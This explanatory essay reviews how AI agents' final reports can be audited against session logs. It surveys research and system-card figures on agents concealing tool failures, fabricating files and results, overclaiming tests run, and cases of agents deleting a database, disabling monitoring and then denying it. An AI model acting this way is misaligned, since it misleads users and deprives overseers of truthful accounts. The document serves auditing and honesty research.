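# Can an AI Assistant Be Audited to Show That It Reported Its Actions Truthfully?

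## What would an audit have to show?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools. It can run commands, edit files, send messages and browse the web, while a plain chatbot only produces text. People give agents jobs that take minutes or hours, and at the end the agent writes a message saying what it did, found and checked. Many users read little else. An audit checks whether that message matches what happened in the session.

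The model only writes text. To have a command run, it writes a request in a fixed format. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, passes the request on and returns the result. One request together with its result is a tool call. The harness also shows text to the user and usually keeps the records. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in all of them only the harness wrote the record.

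A session's trajectory is everything that happened in it: the actions, their results, and any changes on the machine or elsewhere. The log is the stored record of the trajectory. Developers often use one word for both. For example, Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives "trajectory" as another name for the transcript. An auditor needs separate words because a log can omit things that happened and include things that did not.

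The model writes its closing message, the final report, as it writes any other text, while the harness logs tool calls as they occur. The report is also much shorter than the log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the two in 5,851 real coding sessions and found that a report referred to about one action in eleven.

In a hypothetical session, a user asks an agent to fix a bug in a program, run the full test suite (212 automatic checks on the program's behaviour), check a sample file, and email a colleague, Dana. The agent's final report says, "I fixed the bug, ran all 212 tests, all pass, checked the sample file and emailed Dana." The log shows one edited file, one test run filtered to 40 tests, all of which passed, and one call to an email tool, which returned "queued". It has no entry for opening the sample file.

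### Four kinds of misreport

A misreport is a final report that misrepresents the trajectory, through a false statement or an omission. "Ran all 212 tests" is a false claim of action, since the agent ran only 40. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of the same kind. An agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places in a program, but in one of them it had added only the supporting code, so no tooltip appeared.

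"All pass" is a claim about results, and it covers 172 tests that never ran. An agent can also misreport the result of an action it did take. In another case that Yang and colleagues collected, an agent created four to-do files next to six existing ones and reported that the total had risen to fourteen, when it was ten.

An audit should treat claims of verification, such as "Checked the sample file", separately because they tell the user which checks they can skip. One agent in the same collection ran a code checker, filtered the output to lines containing the word "Checked", and then announced "All clean". The remaining line showed that the checker had run over 236 files, but not whether it had found any problems, and a later check found a formatting error.

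Misleading omissions are hard to define. Suppose the agent had written only "fixed the bug, tests pass". Every word might be true of the 40 tests, but the user would still believe in a full run. Yet most omissions are harmless, even in a report that mentions only one action in eleven. The user's request helps to identify the ones that mislead. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) examined runs in which agents were given a set of files to review and did not open all of them. It labelled a report an admission if it disclosed the gap, an explicit overclaim if it claimed full coverage, and an omission if it did not mention the gap. Those omissions were misleading because the user had asked for every file to be reviewed. More generally, an omission counts if it would leave a user who knows the request and reads the report with a false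 belief that bears on whether to accept the work. Auditors will disagree about some cases under this test, but a sharper one would probably require a report as long as the log.

### Lies and errors

A person who writes "I ran all the tests" after running 40 may be lying, or may have forgotten about the filter. An auditor can show that the sentence is false just by comparing it with the trajectory. To show that it is a lie, the auditor would also need evidence of what the writer believed and intended, and a list of commands and results contains little of that. Either way, the user has no warning that 172 tests were not run.

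Researchers who measure misreporting mostly work this way. Smyth and colleagues say that an agent overclaims when its final response asserts an action or a level of completion that evidence in its own context contradicts. This definition "requires no inference about intent". Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sorted complaints from real sessions in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, and their category of "inaccurate self-reporting" likewise covers any misstatement of the status of the agent's own work.

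Smyth and colleagues check a report against tool results that the agent had already received. This separates an overclaim from an ordinary hallucination, which is checked against the input or general knowledge. But the standard misses some false reports. If the email tool had returned "sent" and a mail server had then dropped the message, "emailed Dana" would match everything the agent had seen, and Dana would still have no email. An audit should catch this case because the user would believe something false, though nobody would blame the agent. Blame and intent matter later, when a developer has to choose between retraining a model and repairing a tool.

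### A formal definition and its gaps

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, offer a compact formal definition. Write *g* for the user's goal, *τ* for the trajectory and *R_f* for the final report. A function Φ judges whether the task succeeded and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. It can make that judgement from the trajectory or from the report alone. Misreporting, which they call "agentic upward deception" after subordinates who hide bad news from their superiors, occurs when

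Φ(*R_f*, *g*) > Φ(*τ*, *g*).

The inequality means that the task looks more successful judged by the report than by the trajectory. Since Φ takes only the values 0 and 1, the inequality holds only when the report claims success and the task failed. It does not include motive, and Guo and colleagues say that they do not have a maliciously learned policy in mind. In their tests, broken tools and missing files led all eleven models to conceal failures. An agent that invented stand-in content counted as honest if it disclosed that it had done so.

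In the 212-test session, the user asked for a full test run and did not get one. The trajectory scores 0 and the report scores 1, so the report counts as a misreport under the definition. If the user had asked only for the bug fix and the edit worked, both would score 1 and the inequality would not hold. The report would then not count as a misreport, even though it would still contain a false test count and describe a check that never took place. The definition therefore does not cover false accounts of how a successful result was achieved.

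One fix is to include the required method in the goal, as one of the tests by Guo and colleagues in effect does. The user asks for an answer from a particular file that the agent cannot open, and the same folder contains a decoy with a similar name. An agent that answers from the decoy without saying so has failed the goal, even if the answer looks right. This fix covers only the methods that the user thought to specify. It also doesn't capture degrees of success. An agent that repairs three of ten faults and reports nine scores 0 on both measures, even though it exaggerated. Nor does the fix cover side effects. Guo and colleagues count unreported actions that nobody requested as part of the phenomenon, but an agent that finishes the task and deletes an unrelated folder without reporting it does not satisfy their inequality.

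Yang and colleagues conclude from their cases that task success and faithful reporting are separate properties, and that evidence of success does not show that the report is faithful. An audit therefore has to check the report statement by statement.

### What the auditor needs

An auditor can reach a verdict on a statement only if the log is complete and has not been altered, the statement matches an entry in the log, and that entry establishes what the statement claims about the world.

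Integrity means that nobody has changed or removed log entries since the harness wrote them. Two cryptographic tools help an auditor check this. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of data. The same data always give the same hash, changing one character gives a different one, and nobody has a practical way to construct other data that match a given hash. An auditor who kept the hash of yesterday's log can recompute it today to see whether the log has changed. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a digital signature for a piece of data, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. The signature shows which key holder vouched for the data, and the check fails if the data have changed. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks logs on a scale from no protection through append-only storage and hash chains to signatures. These protections apply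 only after an entry is written. If 40 tests ran but the harness records "212 tests run" and signs the entry, the signature will still be valid.

Completeness means that every action of the kinds the log should cover has an entry. Financial auditors have long distinguished this from whether the recorded events took place, and Zhao (2026) adopts the distinction in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. A record can be incomplete without any tampering. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used research harness that accepts one tool call per turn, as released. When the model sent three calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and saved a record that contained neither the reply nor the rejection. With one of the models they tested, 19 of 28 runs left records with such gaps. The records contained no false entries, and the researchers noticed the gaps only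 because they kept a second log outside the harness. In the 212-test session, the lack of an entry for the sample file is evidence against the agent only if every way of opening a file leaves an entry, including a general command that happens to print the file's contents.

A statement matches a log entry only if both concern the same thing. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that pushed a fix and reported the live service "deployed and healthy", when the healthy result was for an older version of the code. An entry can also contain too little detail to check a statement against. Nian and colleagues describe a log that records a database query but not the query's text or the data it returned. If the test entry in the invented session read only "ran tests", without the command's options, a run of 40 tests and a run of 212 would look identical. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety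 Research Priorities* (2026) calls on developers to log parameters, outputs and outcomes along with the tool calls.

Whether a statement matches the log also depends on what the statement means. "Emailed Dana" could mean that the agent handed a message to the mail system or that the message arrived. Zhao, who writes about the claims firms make about their agents, requires that the scope, the records, the writers of those records and the decision rule be fixed before anyone reads the evidence. An auditor should likewise fix the meaning of each sentence in an agent's final report before reading the log, because an auditor who reads the log first can choose whichever meaning fits it.

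An entry can pass all these tests without establishing that the intended result was achieved. Anthropic's example is a flight-booking agent that writes "Your flight has been booked", when what counts is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Similarly, "Queued" shows that a mail system accepted a message, not that the message was delivered, and an edited file doesn't show that the bug is gone. In one case from Yang and colleagues, the agent merged its changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But the work had gone to the wrong branch, a separate line of the code, and the change the user was waiting for had made no progress.

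### Why a clean verdict is harder to reach

Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim: the records may support it, contradict it, or leave it undecidable. The verdicts on the statements in the invented report are as follows.

| Statement | What the log holds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "fixed the bug" | one edited file | undecidable, unless one of the 40 tests reproduces the bug |
| "ran all 212 tests" | one run of 40 tests | contradicted, if the log would hold any other run |
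| "all pass" | 40 passes | undecidable for the other 172 |
| "checked the sample file" | no entry that opens it | contradicted, if the log covers every way of reading a file |
| "emailed Dana" | a call to the email tool, answered "queued" | supported if it means "handed to the mail system", undecidable if it means "delivered" |

One contradicted row is enough to show that the agent misreported. Both contradictions here rest on something missing from the log, so they hold only if the log is complete in the relevant respect, a condition Zhao insists on. Other contradictions can be shown from an incomplete log. If the agent had added "I changed no other files", one genuine entry for a second edit would refute it, even if other entries were missing. To support that sentence, the auditor would need a log that could not have missed an edit.

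To clear the report, an audit must mark every row "supported" and also show that the agent left out nothing the user needed to know, which no row covers. Zhao argues that a log written by the audited party cannot show this, and the argument also applies to final reports. Suppose a log records a perfect session, in which the agent ran 212 tests and opened the sample file. That may be all that happened, or the agent may also have overwritten a colleague's file by a route the harness does not record and left this out of its report. The log is identical in both cases, so any rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict for both, and "no misreport" would be wrong for one of them. Signing the log does not help, because the signature would be valid in both cases.

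Undecidable cases are common enough in practice to matter. Yang and colleagues started with 395 claims that agents had corrected, or admitted were wrong or unsupported, after users challenged them. Even with those admissions and corrections, they could not settle 56 of the claims because the records did not establish the state of the work at the time. In such cases, Zhao advises returning "undecidable" and naming the record that would have settled the claim.

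## How often do assistants misreport what they did, and why?

Published rates of misreporting range from under 2% to over 95%, depending on the model, the task and what the testers count. Most of these tests put an agent in situations where it is likely to fail, then measure how often it conceals the failure. A user whose sessions mostly go well will see false reports much less often. Only rough estimates exist for ordinary use, and most come from the developers.

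### A benchmark of broken tools

Guo and colleagues, who proposed the formal definition of misreporting, also produced some of the most detailed figures on it. They built 200 tasks in which something mundane goes wrong, covering eight kinds of setting, including medicine and law. The language models Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 drafted the tasks from templates. The researchers then reviewed the drafts by hand and removed any wording that pressed the agent to succeed or warned it against making things up.

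The agents worked in Smolagents, an open-source harness with a dedicated tool for giving the user a final answer. They could search the web and list the files in a folder. The broken tools returned error messages, so an agent had evidence that the call had failed. The harness also blocked agents from writing code to open the file instead. The table gives the share of runs that ended in each kind of misreport.

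| What goes wrong | What counts as a misreport | Average of 11 models | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool can open the attached file | answering without reporting the failure | 62.5% | 27.5% to 97.5% |
| The file opens but lacks the information | answering without mentioning the gap | 76.4% | 55% to 90% |
| The file will not open, but a decoy with a similar name will | answering from the decoy without reporting the failure | 53.6% | 2.5% to 90% |
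| The agent has no download tool | not reporting the failed download | 72% | 30% to 97.5% |
| | fabricating the file | 22% | 5% to 42.5% |
| The file to download does not exist | not reporting that it is missing | about 60% | 0% to 82.5% |
| | fabricating the file | 45% | 0% to 70% |

In the fabrication cases, an agent wrote a document itself, saved it under the name the user had asked for, and in the worst runs then analysed it as though it had come from the web. A run counted as honest if the answer or the file even hinted that the content was synthetic. GPT-5 often wrote such files too, but it labelled them, so none of its runs counted as dishonest when the requested file did not exist. When the download tool was missing, however, it failed to report the problem in 72.5% of runs.

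Some of the download tasks included a follow-up question about the file's contents. Agents invented an answer in 97% of these cases when the tool was missing and in 90% when the file did not exist. Both rates seem to cover only runs in which the agent had already concealed the failed download, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 100% rate of invented answers but concealed the failure in only 30% of its runs with the missing tool.

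Confusion is unlikely to explain all of the misreports in the logs. In one run, the agent's code printed "Dose found: None". The agent should have reported this result, which was only a few lines earlier in its context, but it gave the user a specific dose of a blood thinner with a plausible explanation.

GPT-5 also served as the judge. It read the instruction, the document's contents and the agent's final response, and answered simple questions, such as whether the response mentioned a failure to read the file. It therefore judged its own responses as well as those of ten other models, on tasks it had helped to write. This is not ideal, but the questions are easy, and only a very poor judge would produce averages this high from honest reports. Chance matters more when comparing individual models. Every per-model rate behind the table is a multiple of 2.5%, which is consistent with 40 tasks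 of each type and one run per task. With only 40 tasks, a model's rate of 60% could be off by about 15 points in either direction.

All eleven models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have released several generations since. The benchmark also makes the part of the task it tests impossible, so 62.5% is the chance that one of these agents, when unable to open a file, would answer anyway without mentioning it, rather than the chance that any given report is false.

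Telling the agents to be honest reduced misreporting. The researchers instructed three of the models not to guess or simulate and to report any anomaly promptly. On the reading tasks, misreports fell from 77.5% to 30% for GLM-4.5, from 83.3% to 50% for Kimi K2, and from 63.8% to 25% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus. Such instructions take only a sentence or two and are worth adding, but a user still could not rely on the report.

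### What the developers have measured

Developers publish a system card with each major model to describe its tests and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates how GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship in July 2026, would behave in ordinary ChatGPT use. OpenAI took past conversations with the older GPT-5.5, from users who let the company use their data to improve its models, and had both models write a new final reply to each. Software then labelled the replies. GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 and concealed uncertainty about 10% less often.

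Unlike most honesty tests, this one uses replies to real requests, but the result is weak. OpenAI accepted a 10% chance of a false alarm for each category and didn't correct for comparing many categories. When it checked simulated GPT-5.5 replies against GPT-5.5's real traffic, the rates typically differed by a factor of 1.5. Comparing one simulation with another removes some of this error, but a 30% change is still small compared with that error.

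OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes two tests of whether models describe their work truthfully in their final messages. The first gives the model coding tasks and counts misleading statements in its final response, including false claims about its actions, tool access, verification and work running in the background. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. The second gives the model a task that would normally need a web search, makes the search tool unavailable, and counts final messages that do not acknowledge this. Sol failed ten times as often as Astra.

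OpenAI selected the coding tasks to draw out dishonesty and ran both tests without the standard instructions that its products include to prevent it, so the rates in everyday use should be lower. A later appendix to the card gives absolute figures for the search test, again at maximum effort, of 77.8% for Sol and 1.6% for Astra, which differ by a factor of nearly fifty, not ten. OpenAI had updated the test slightly in the meantime, which may or may not explain the discrepancy, so it would be unwise to combine the two sets of results. Either way, Sol, released in July 2026, did badly, and failed to disclose a missing tool about as often as the agents that Guo and colleagues had tested the year before.

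OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. Each model wrote a new final turn, while another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor then flagged misbehaviour and rated its severity from 0 to 4. It flagged 13.6% of tasks for Astra and 19.5% for Sol at levels 1 and 2. Overclaiming success usually belongs at the low end of the scale, but so do many other faults, so 13.6% is closer to an upper limit on the misreports the monitor caught than to an estimate of them. Deception and concealed uncertainty were among the categories that became less common.

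Astra may have behaved well partly because it recognised the tests. Its reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. In one simulated research task run by Apollo Research, an outside testing group, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. In some follow-up conversations, Astra repeated the false claims to a human or withheld a correction. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in about half of Apollo's samples at maximum effort, and Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

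Anthropic tests whether a model reports work honestly by giving it a prewritten coding session, in which tests fail and features are missing, and asking for a summary. Digital Applied (2026), a blog that cites Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5, reports that 65.2% of summaries were dishonest for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. These second-hand figures need checking against the card. If they are right, the drop in dishonesty is as steep as the one OpenAI reports.

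A model can improve on one kind of honesty without improving on another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model was more accurate overall than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but hallucinated factual claims slightly more often. It also describes "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. A model with this habit could write "this fixed it" in a final report when it should write "I think this fixed it".

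Astra's 1.6% and the 3.7% for Opus 4.8 can't be fairly compared because the two models were given different tasks. Astra only had to mention one obvious obstacle that it had just met, while Opus 4.8 had to find several failures in a long record and judge which ones the user needed to hear about. The companies also use their own tasks, instructions to the model and definitions of dishonesty, and each developer grades its own models. Some of OpenAI's results are ratios to an earlier OpenAI model, so they can't be compared with other developers' results. A fair comparison would put both models through the same tasks in the same harness with the same judge, as Guo and colleagues did with eleven models.

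### Cases from real work

Public cases go back at least to April 2025, when Transluce, a research group, reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code that it had no tool to run. That July, Replit's coding agent deleted a user's live database and wrongly told him he could not roll back the deletion.

OpenAI describes a more recent case in which GPT-5.6 Sol updated an internal research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although nobody had computed it. When a user challenged the claim, the model checked the script and found that it assigned the known target value to the result instead of calculating it from the integral. According to the summary by OpenAI's monitoring software, the model knew this when it wrote the claim. An auditor could refute the claim from the script alone, without settling whether the model knew. But an auditor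 who checked only the output would have accepted the claim, because the script would have printed the right number.

OpenAI mentions other cases of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results, and judges the absolute rates to be low. Anthropic has published similar material. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on the system card for Claude Mythos 5, describes six recurring failure patterns across 886 real sessions at Anthropic. The model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

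The fullest collection of incidents is *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an online catalogue by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models. In June 2026 it held 44 incidents in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR scores each one for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* defines deception as any step to avoid detection or conceal evidence, such as lying to users, discouraging them from looking into a falsehood, or choosing a method because it is less likely to be caught.

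Of the 44 incidents, 25 combined overreach with deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter article about METR's findings, describes an especially subtle case. An agent that had accidentally seen the correct answer to its problem widened the confidence interval around its own estimate so that the result would not look "implausibly tight". A user who checked the estimate would have found it correct but would still have been misled about how the agent got it.

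None of the agents took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents if anyone had applied it. But the catalogue can only contain incidents that somebody noticed, so it would be much less likely to include an agent that had erased the evidence from its log. METR says it cannot rule out more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

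The counts are not rates either. METR took the 18 incidents it found most interesting from its own capability tests, where it had found more than 100 solutions that it considered cheating. Another 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post, and companies taking part in a METR assessment shared the last two anonymously. Anthropic's large share may only mean that it publishes more. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so the catalogue is closer to normal work than the benchmarks are. It also includes only deliberate acts, so it would exclude an agent that lost track of which tests it had run.

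### Why agents misreport

The clearest evidence on causes comes from experiments in which Guo and colleagues changed one feature of the request at a time. They chose the three models named above because those models misreported a lot, so the effects may be smaller in other models.

Many of the reading tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list or only a Python dictionary. Without this requirement, the share of runs with an unreported failure fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. Guo and colleagues suspect that the format pushes the agent to put compliance ahead of honesty. A simpler explanation is that an answer consisting of the letter B has no room for "I could not open the file". Developers often impose formats like this so that other software can read an agent's output. Adding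 a field for problems would give the agent somewhere to report them. However, even when the agent could answer in any format, it did not report the failure in at least 47.5% of runs with each model.

Including a second task in the same request also made some agents less likely to report a failure. When the researchers asked only for the download, without the analysis that was meant to follow, unreported failures fell from 90% to 70% for DeepSeek, from 90% to 76.3% for Kimi and hardly at all for GLM. They suggest that agents report their success on the later task and leave out the earlier failure. However, the share of runs with a made-up file stayed the same for DeepSeek and rose by five or six points for the other two. Removing hints about what the missing file contained made little difference to any measure, so the request does not obviously explain why agents forge documents.

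Guo and colleagues also propose broader causes, for which the evidence is less direct. One is that agents receive only weak signals of failure. An error message is one line of text among many, with no penalty attached and usually no instruction about how to respond, so the agent may treat it as a glitch and carry on. Their own results fit this idea. A file that opens normally but lacks the needed information produces no error message, and ten of the eleven models concealed this problem more often than they concealed a failure to open the file.

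Guo and colleagues later tried a stronger signal by giving an agent a dedicated tool for reporting failure. Unreported failures with the broken file reader dropped from 92.5% to 25%, and fabrication of nonexistent files dropped from 62.5% to 27.5%. But when the download tool was missing, the agent still failed to report the problem in 87.5% of runs, down from 97.5%. The experiment cannot fully isolate the cause, because giving the agent a reporting tool also implies that failure is an acceptable outcome. This hardly matters to someone building a harness, since the tool is easy to add and leaves an entry in the log.

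OpenAI found a similar pattern when it studied whether a monitor could detect misbehaviour from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it acts or answers. Some tests involved unreliable tools or impossible coding tasks. In the cases the monitor missed, GPT-5.6 Sol had recognised that its tools were unavailable, but it often treated the failure as temporary, considered speculative workarounds, or even planned to disclose the problem. Its final response could then present unverified work as finished. A model can apparently detect a failure and plan to disclose it, yet still leave it out of its report to the user.

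Training is another proposed cause. Developers train models to produce answers that look helpful and complete, and benchmarks usually reward finishing a task more than admitting that it cannot be done. If graders see only a plausible final answer, a confident false report gets the same reward as a true one, and an honest "I couldn't do this" gets less. Most people who write about the problem make some version of this argument, and it is persuasive, but the evidence here includes no controlled comparison in which two copies of a model are trained under different rewards and tested on the same broken tools.

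The evidence on why assistants misreport is circumstantial. Guo and colleagues attribute GPT-5's perfect score on the nonexistent-file test to OpenAI's specific training against deception. But GPT-5 concealed a broken file reader in 62.5% of runs, so if the training explains the perfect score, it did not carry over to a very similar situation. OpenAI suspects that GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped and fabricated results partly because it was more persistent than GPT-5.5 at the highest levels of reasoning effort. The company has seen stronger effects when the instructions emphasise persistence. A model that has learned not to give up on a task has fewer occasions to report failure. Astra's improvement suggests that training can also reduce misreporting. OpenAI says it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions during Astra's training, but it changed so much else between the two models that outsiders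 cannot tell which change was responsible. Guo and colleagues propose training agents specifically to make their final responses reflect real progress.

An agent can also give a false report because it has lost the facts. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session the harness may replace the early part with a summary. If the summary includes "tests pass" but omits the filter, the agent has no record at the end that it ran 40 tests rather than 212. The benchmark by Guo and colleagues cannot detect this because its tasks are short.

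OpenAI's tests of dots, its always-on agents built on Astra, come a little closer. OpenAI gave Astra simulated time budgets of between four minutes and a year. Astra's rate of misleading statements in coding tasks stayed very low, and it failed to mention the missing search tool in 2.5% to 3.3% of runs, against 1.6% without a time budget. But a longer time budget doesn't necessarily give an agent more to remember. In another test, dots worked through a chain of related tasks whose permissions kept changing. Increasing the number of tasks in between from five to ten raised moderate breaches of scope from 8.6% to 19.7% of samples. These were unauthorised actions, not false reports, but they show that an agent can lose track of earlier details as the work accumulates. OpenAI advises users of GPT-5.6 to supervise coding agents, particularly over long sessions.

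Qualifications can also get lost each time an agent delegates work. Many harnesses let an agent hand part of a job to sub-agents, which do the work and report back. Suppose that in the 212-test session a sub-agent had run the 40 tests and told the main agent "all tests pass", and the main agent had repeated this to the user. As with the email that a mail server dropped, the main agent's report would be false but would match everything it had seen. Like the user, the main agent usually reads a report and not the log behind it. It is unclear how often this happens in practice. An auditor would need the sub-agent's log as well as the main agent's to find the error.

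## Can the assistant's own account settle the matter?

The easiest way to check a final report is to ask the agent about it. A user who reads "I ran all 212 tests" can write back, "Did you run all of them?" But the answer comes from the same model working from the same context, so whatever made the report false can make the answer false too. An agent that hid the test filter to look successful has the same reason to hide it again, and one that lost the filter when the harness summarised the session still has no record of it. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had removed a monitoring component and then denied it when a user asked directly, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) and The News International's *OpenAI admits AI agents weakened internal safety monitors and falsely denied it*.

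A little arithmetic shows how much such an answer is worth. Let *p* be the chance that a report is false before anyone asks, and *m* the chance that an agent with a false report stands by it when asked. If agents with true reports always stand by them, the chance that a report is false even though the agent has confirmed it is

*pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*).

Suppose one report in five is false, and we ask the agent whether its report is true. If agents stand by nine false reports in ten, a "yes" lowers the chance that the report is false from 20% to 18%. If they stand by only one in ten, the chance falls to about 2%. The value of asking therefore depends heavily on *m*, the share of false reports that agents stand by. Asking three times adds little, because an agent that has stood by a false report once will probably do so again.

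A question can also help by prompting the agent to recheck the evidence, as happened when a user challenged GPT-5.6 Sol about the equation it had not computed. But the proof was in the script, not in the agent's answer. The 395 claims that Yang and colleagues collected show that agents can back down when challenged, but the collection includes only cases where they did, so it can't show how often a challenge fails.

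There is some evidence that an agent's account is least reliable when its work has departed from its plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced the stated plan, the log and the final report of each coding session to sequences of six kinds of action, such as reading, writing and running commands. They measured whether the report's sequence fitted better inside the plan or inside the log. Reports did not generally fit the plan better than the log, but their fit shifted towards the plan as the agent's actions departed from it. Reports mentioned about the same share of actions whether or not a human later had to correct the work, so a report that left out many actions was not a sign of faulty work.

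A user could instead ask a more general question, such as whether the agent usually admits its failures. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve models to predict their own behaviour across nine evaluations, including ones on lying under pressure and cheating. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with what they did, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. Showing a model the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. The main effect of asking a model about itself was that it predicted less harmful behaviour than it did for a generic agent. These were forecasts, and an agent describing a finished session has at least some of the record in front of it, but its general claim that it always reports failures is still very weak evidence.

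### Training a model to confess

OpenAI has tried to make *m* smaller by changing what a model gains from the second answer. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the method, which Manas Joglekar and colleagues at the company developed.

1. The model answers the user as usual, and the training process rewards the answer for correctness, helpfulness, style and so on.
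2. A system message, an instruction from the operator and not the user, asks for a confession about that answer.
3. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have satisfied. It judges whether the answer satisfied each one, explains why, and adds any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
4. A separate reward model scores the confession for the completeness of the list, the accuracy of the judgements and the coverage of uncertainties. This score never affects the reward for the original answer.

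A model that cheated on a test therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating, and gets more for admitting it. In the 212-test session, the confession should list "run the full test suite" as an objective and mark it as failed.

The reward model has no access to the truth, so a persuasive false confession could also earn a reward. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect training to favor honesty anyway. Honesty earns more reward if the reward model accepts honest admissions more often than false denials, even if it sometimes misjudges both. They think it will, because a model that cheated can point to how it did so, and confirming one specific fault is easier than searching a whole answer for unknown ones.

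OpenAI tested this by training a model against a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write sentences that alternated between exactly 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to print "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. During training, the judge became worse at detecting failures in the answers. The same judge scored the confessions, but they became more accurate, until they covered nearly all of the model's failures. This supports the argument well, though a miscounted sentence is among the easiest faults to confess.

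OpenAI then ran a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to confess on tests designed to provoke cheating, hallucination and other misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This figure is *pm*, the share of all cases that end in an unadmitted violation, but an auditor would want *m*, the share of violations that go unadmitted. The model failed to admit one violation in ten if it broke instructions in 44% of cases, but two in five if it broke them in 11%. The higher violation rate may be closer to the truth because the tests aimed to provoke violations, but the rate can't be worked out from the average alone.

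In their follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a slightly improved version of the training. When the model had behaved well, its confessions mostly reported this or did not mention the matter, even before training. When it had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to name the behaviour as the reason it had failed an objective, whereas before it had often reported being unsure. Results got worse on one test, which checked for sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). There, the trained model often admitted submitting wrong answers without admitting why. An auditor of final reports could accept this omission, since the admission already shows that the answers were wrong.

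OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal misbehaviour without preventing it, and that it used fairly little computing power and data. Almost all the missed violations came from real confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. OpenAI presents this as reassuring, which it is for the study of deliberate deception, but it leaves a serious gap for an audit, because an agent that mistakenly believes it ran 212 tests will not confess to an error. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer honestly about what the form asks and leave out what nobody thought to ask. It could easily omit an overwritten file in a colleague's folder, for example.

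Other researchers have trained models to confess in different ways. Self-report fine-tuning trains a model on short conversations in which the assistant answers a factual question, falsely half the time, and then truthfully says whether it lied. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li and colleagues (2026) found that questioning models trained this way exposed hidden objectives with an F1 score of 0.98. F1 combines the share of real cases caught with the share of accusations that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The baseline without this training lied under the same questioning and scored 0. Chaurasia, Tan and Li later reported that the training also causes the model to make more factual mistakes on questions like those it trained on. *Split Personality Training* (2026) leaves the main model unchanged and trains the honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that stays switched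 off while the model does its normal work.

Confessions can also be false, so an auditor has to check them as well as denials. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes experiments on 14 hidden quirks that researchers had planted in models. The confession rate varied greatly with the quirk and with which of three questions the researchers asked. A control model with no planted quirk still produced a specific, sinister-sounding confession, with details that largely followed the wording of the question.

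### What the model believes its grader wants

The case for confessions assumes that a model does what earns reward and that honesty earns it. If so, a model's honesty might change with its beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores its output. In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a joint project of Apollo Research and OpenAI.

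The researchers took snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. They made two copies of each snapshot and trained both on invented articles, papers and textbooks. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. They then gave both copies the same task and compared their behaviour.

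A simpler experiment would state the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model may disbelieve the statement or treat it as a test, as GPT-5.5 did in one example. The experiment uses two copies because reading many documents about honesty may make a model more honest, whatever it thinks the grader wants. Both copies read about honesty and task completion, so the difference between them should mostly reflect who they think wants honesty and who they think wants task completion.

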